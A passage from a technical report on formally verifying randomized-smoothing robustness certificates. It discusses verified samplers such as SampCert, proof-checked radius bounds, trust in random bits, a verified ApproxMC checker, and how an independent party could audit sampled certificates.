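3. a program that provably draws noise from the right distribution;
4. a calculation of the radius that never rounds it up;
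5. a source of random bits, which users have to trust.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which studies noise levels that vary between inputs, has Lean versions of all its theoretical results and proofs, according to its acknowledgements. This claim covers the theorems but not a sampling program. Anyone reusing the Lean code would need to check whether it proves the original smoothing theorem or assumes it.

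A proof assistant can check the earlier argument for the binomial bound because the argument uses only finite sums. *StatClaim* (2026) contains a similar Lean proof for Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. The proof shows that if the true proportions are equal, the test wrongly reports a difference with probability at most $\alpha$, for all sample sizes and every shared value of the proportions from 0 to 1.

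Verified samplers exist because differential privacy also needs correct noise, and floating-point errors have caused serious privacy breaches. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a Lean library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Its main sampler draws from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers in its privacy products.

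SampCert builds every sampler from four operations: return a value, run one step after another, draw a random byte, and repeat a loop. Loops are the hardest to verify because they have no fixed length. For example, a loop that tosses a biased coin until the first failure should end at toss $z$ with probability $(1-t)t^{z-1}$, where $t$ is the probability that each toss succeeds. The proof uses versions of the loop that stop after a fixed number of rounds. It shows that once this number is large enough, outcome $z$ has exactly the right probability, and more rounds do not change it.

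The Gaussian sampler draws candidates from a simpler distribution and rejects some of them, using only whole numbers and fractions. In tests, it ran more than twice as fast as an earlier unverified implementation of the same method. In one version of SampCert, the trusted code is 57 lines of C++ that carry out the basic operations. Users also have to trust the operating system's random bytes.

SampCert's discrete noise cannot simply replace the noise in CERTIFY, because the smoothing theorem applies to continuous Gaussian noise. The theorem still applies to the repair by Voráček and Hein, which needs only uniformly random 64-bit integers. SampCert's verified uniform sampler can provide these integers, but someone would still have to prove that the table that converts them to noise is correct.

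It may also be possible to use the discrete Gaussian directly. SampCert includes a proof of an upper bound on the Rényi divergence between two discrete Gaussians with different centres, and Li and colleagues based their 2018 smoothing certificate on the same divergence. If the image and the attack both consist of whole brightness levels, the two results could be combined without any continuous noise. The radius would be smaller, at about 0.52 instead of 0.64 in the panda example with exact probabilities.

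The radius calculation uses $\Phi^{-1}$, which a computer cannot evaluate exactly. A verified program could avoid computing it by checking an answer proposed by ordinary software. Suppose "panda" gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, and the software proposes a lower bound of 0.897 on the true share and a radius of 0.63. The verified program only has to confirm that a true share of 0.897 would produce 90,000 or more votes with probability at most 0.001, and that $\Phi(0.63/0.5)$, which is about 0.896, is at most 0.897. It can check both inequalities using approximations with proven error limits.

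No formal proof can show that a computer's random bits are random. At 64 bits per pixel value, smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour image needs about 120 gigabytes of random data. In practice, these bits would come from a cryptographic generator, whose security is an unproved assumption.

### A formal proof of a probabilistic guarantee

Randomised programs can be formally verified, as well as deterministic rules. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) verifies the guarantee of ApproxMC, a randomised program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has. Counting these solutions is the #P-hard problem that the report's earlier hardness argument reduced to computing $p_A$.

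ApproxMC adds random constraints to the formula, each of which a given solution satisfies with probability one half. When few enough solutions remain, it counts them and doubles the count once for each constraint. Each estimate falls outside the permitted range with probability at most 0.36. At the default settings, ApproxMC makes nine estimates and returns the median, which can fall outside that range only if at least five of the estimates do. The probability of this is at most 0.19, below the chosen limit of 0.2.

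Tan and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that the algorithm returns a count within the permitted range with at least the stated probability. They did not verify the fast program that people use. A trusted source gives the same random bits to this program and to a verified checker. The program then supplies evidence for its count, such as lists of solutions and proofs that no others exist. A second theorem shows that the checker accepts a wrong count with probability at most 0.2 at the default settings, even if the program is faulty.

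In tests, the checker confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 results within the time and memory limits. On average, it took 4.6 times as long as the program that produced the results. The project also uncovered a slight bias in ApproxMC's random bits, an infinite loop for some random seeds, and a missing condition in the published proof.

A proof assistant can therefore verify a probabilistic guarantee, but the theorem is still about a probability. Tan and colleagues say their results hold "modulo a trusted random bit generator". The table compares what a similar proof of CERTIFY would establish with what a proof would establish for a voting ensemble of the networks that Tobler and colleagues can certify.

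| | Voting ensemble | CERTIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Proved result | Every certificate is true | Each run issues a false certificate with probability at most α |
| Mathematics | Finite counting and matrix norms | Gaussian probabilities and binomial sums |
| Networks covered | Fully connected, ReLU units, exact arithmetic | Any fixed function, including its rounding errors |
| Random bits | None | Must be unbiased and independent |

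Smoothing requires more assumptions overall but fewer about the network, so a proof that CERTIFY is correct does not have to model the network's layers or arithmetic.

An outsider who has the network can recompute a deterministic certificate and should get the same answer. With sampling, a company could run CERTIFY many times and publish only the luckiest result, even if its software is fully verified. A possible remedy, based on the arrangement that Tan and colleagues use, is for the company to commit to a network and an input before an independent party supplies the random bits for a single run. To check the reported votes, an auditor would have to run the network again on every noisy copy of the input, which would take about as much computation as the original certificate.
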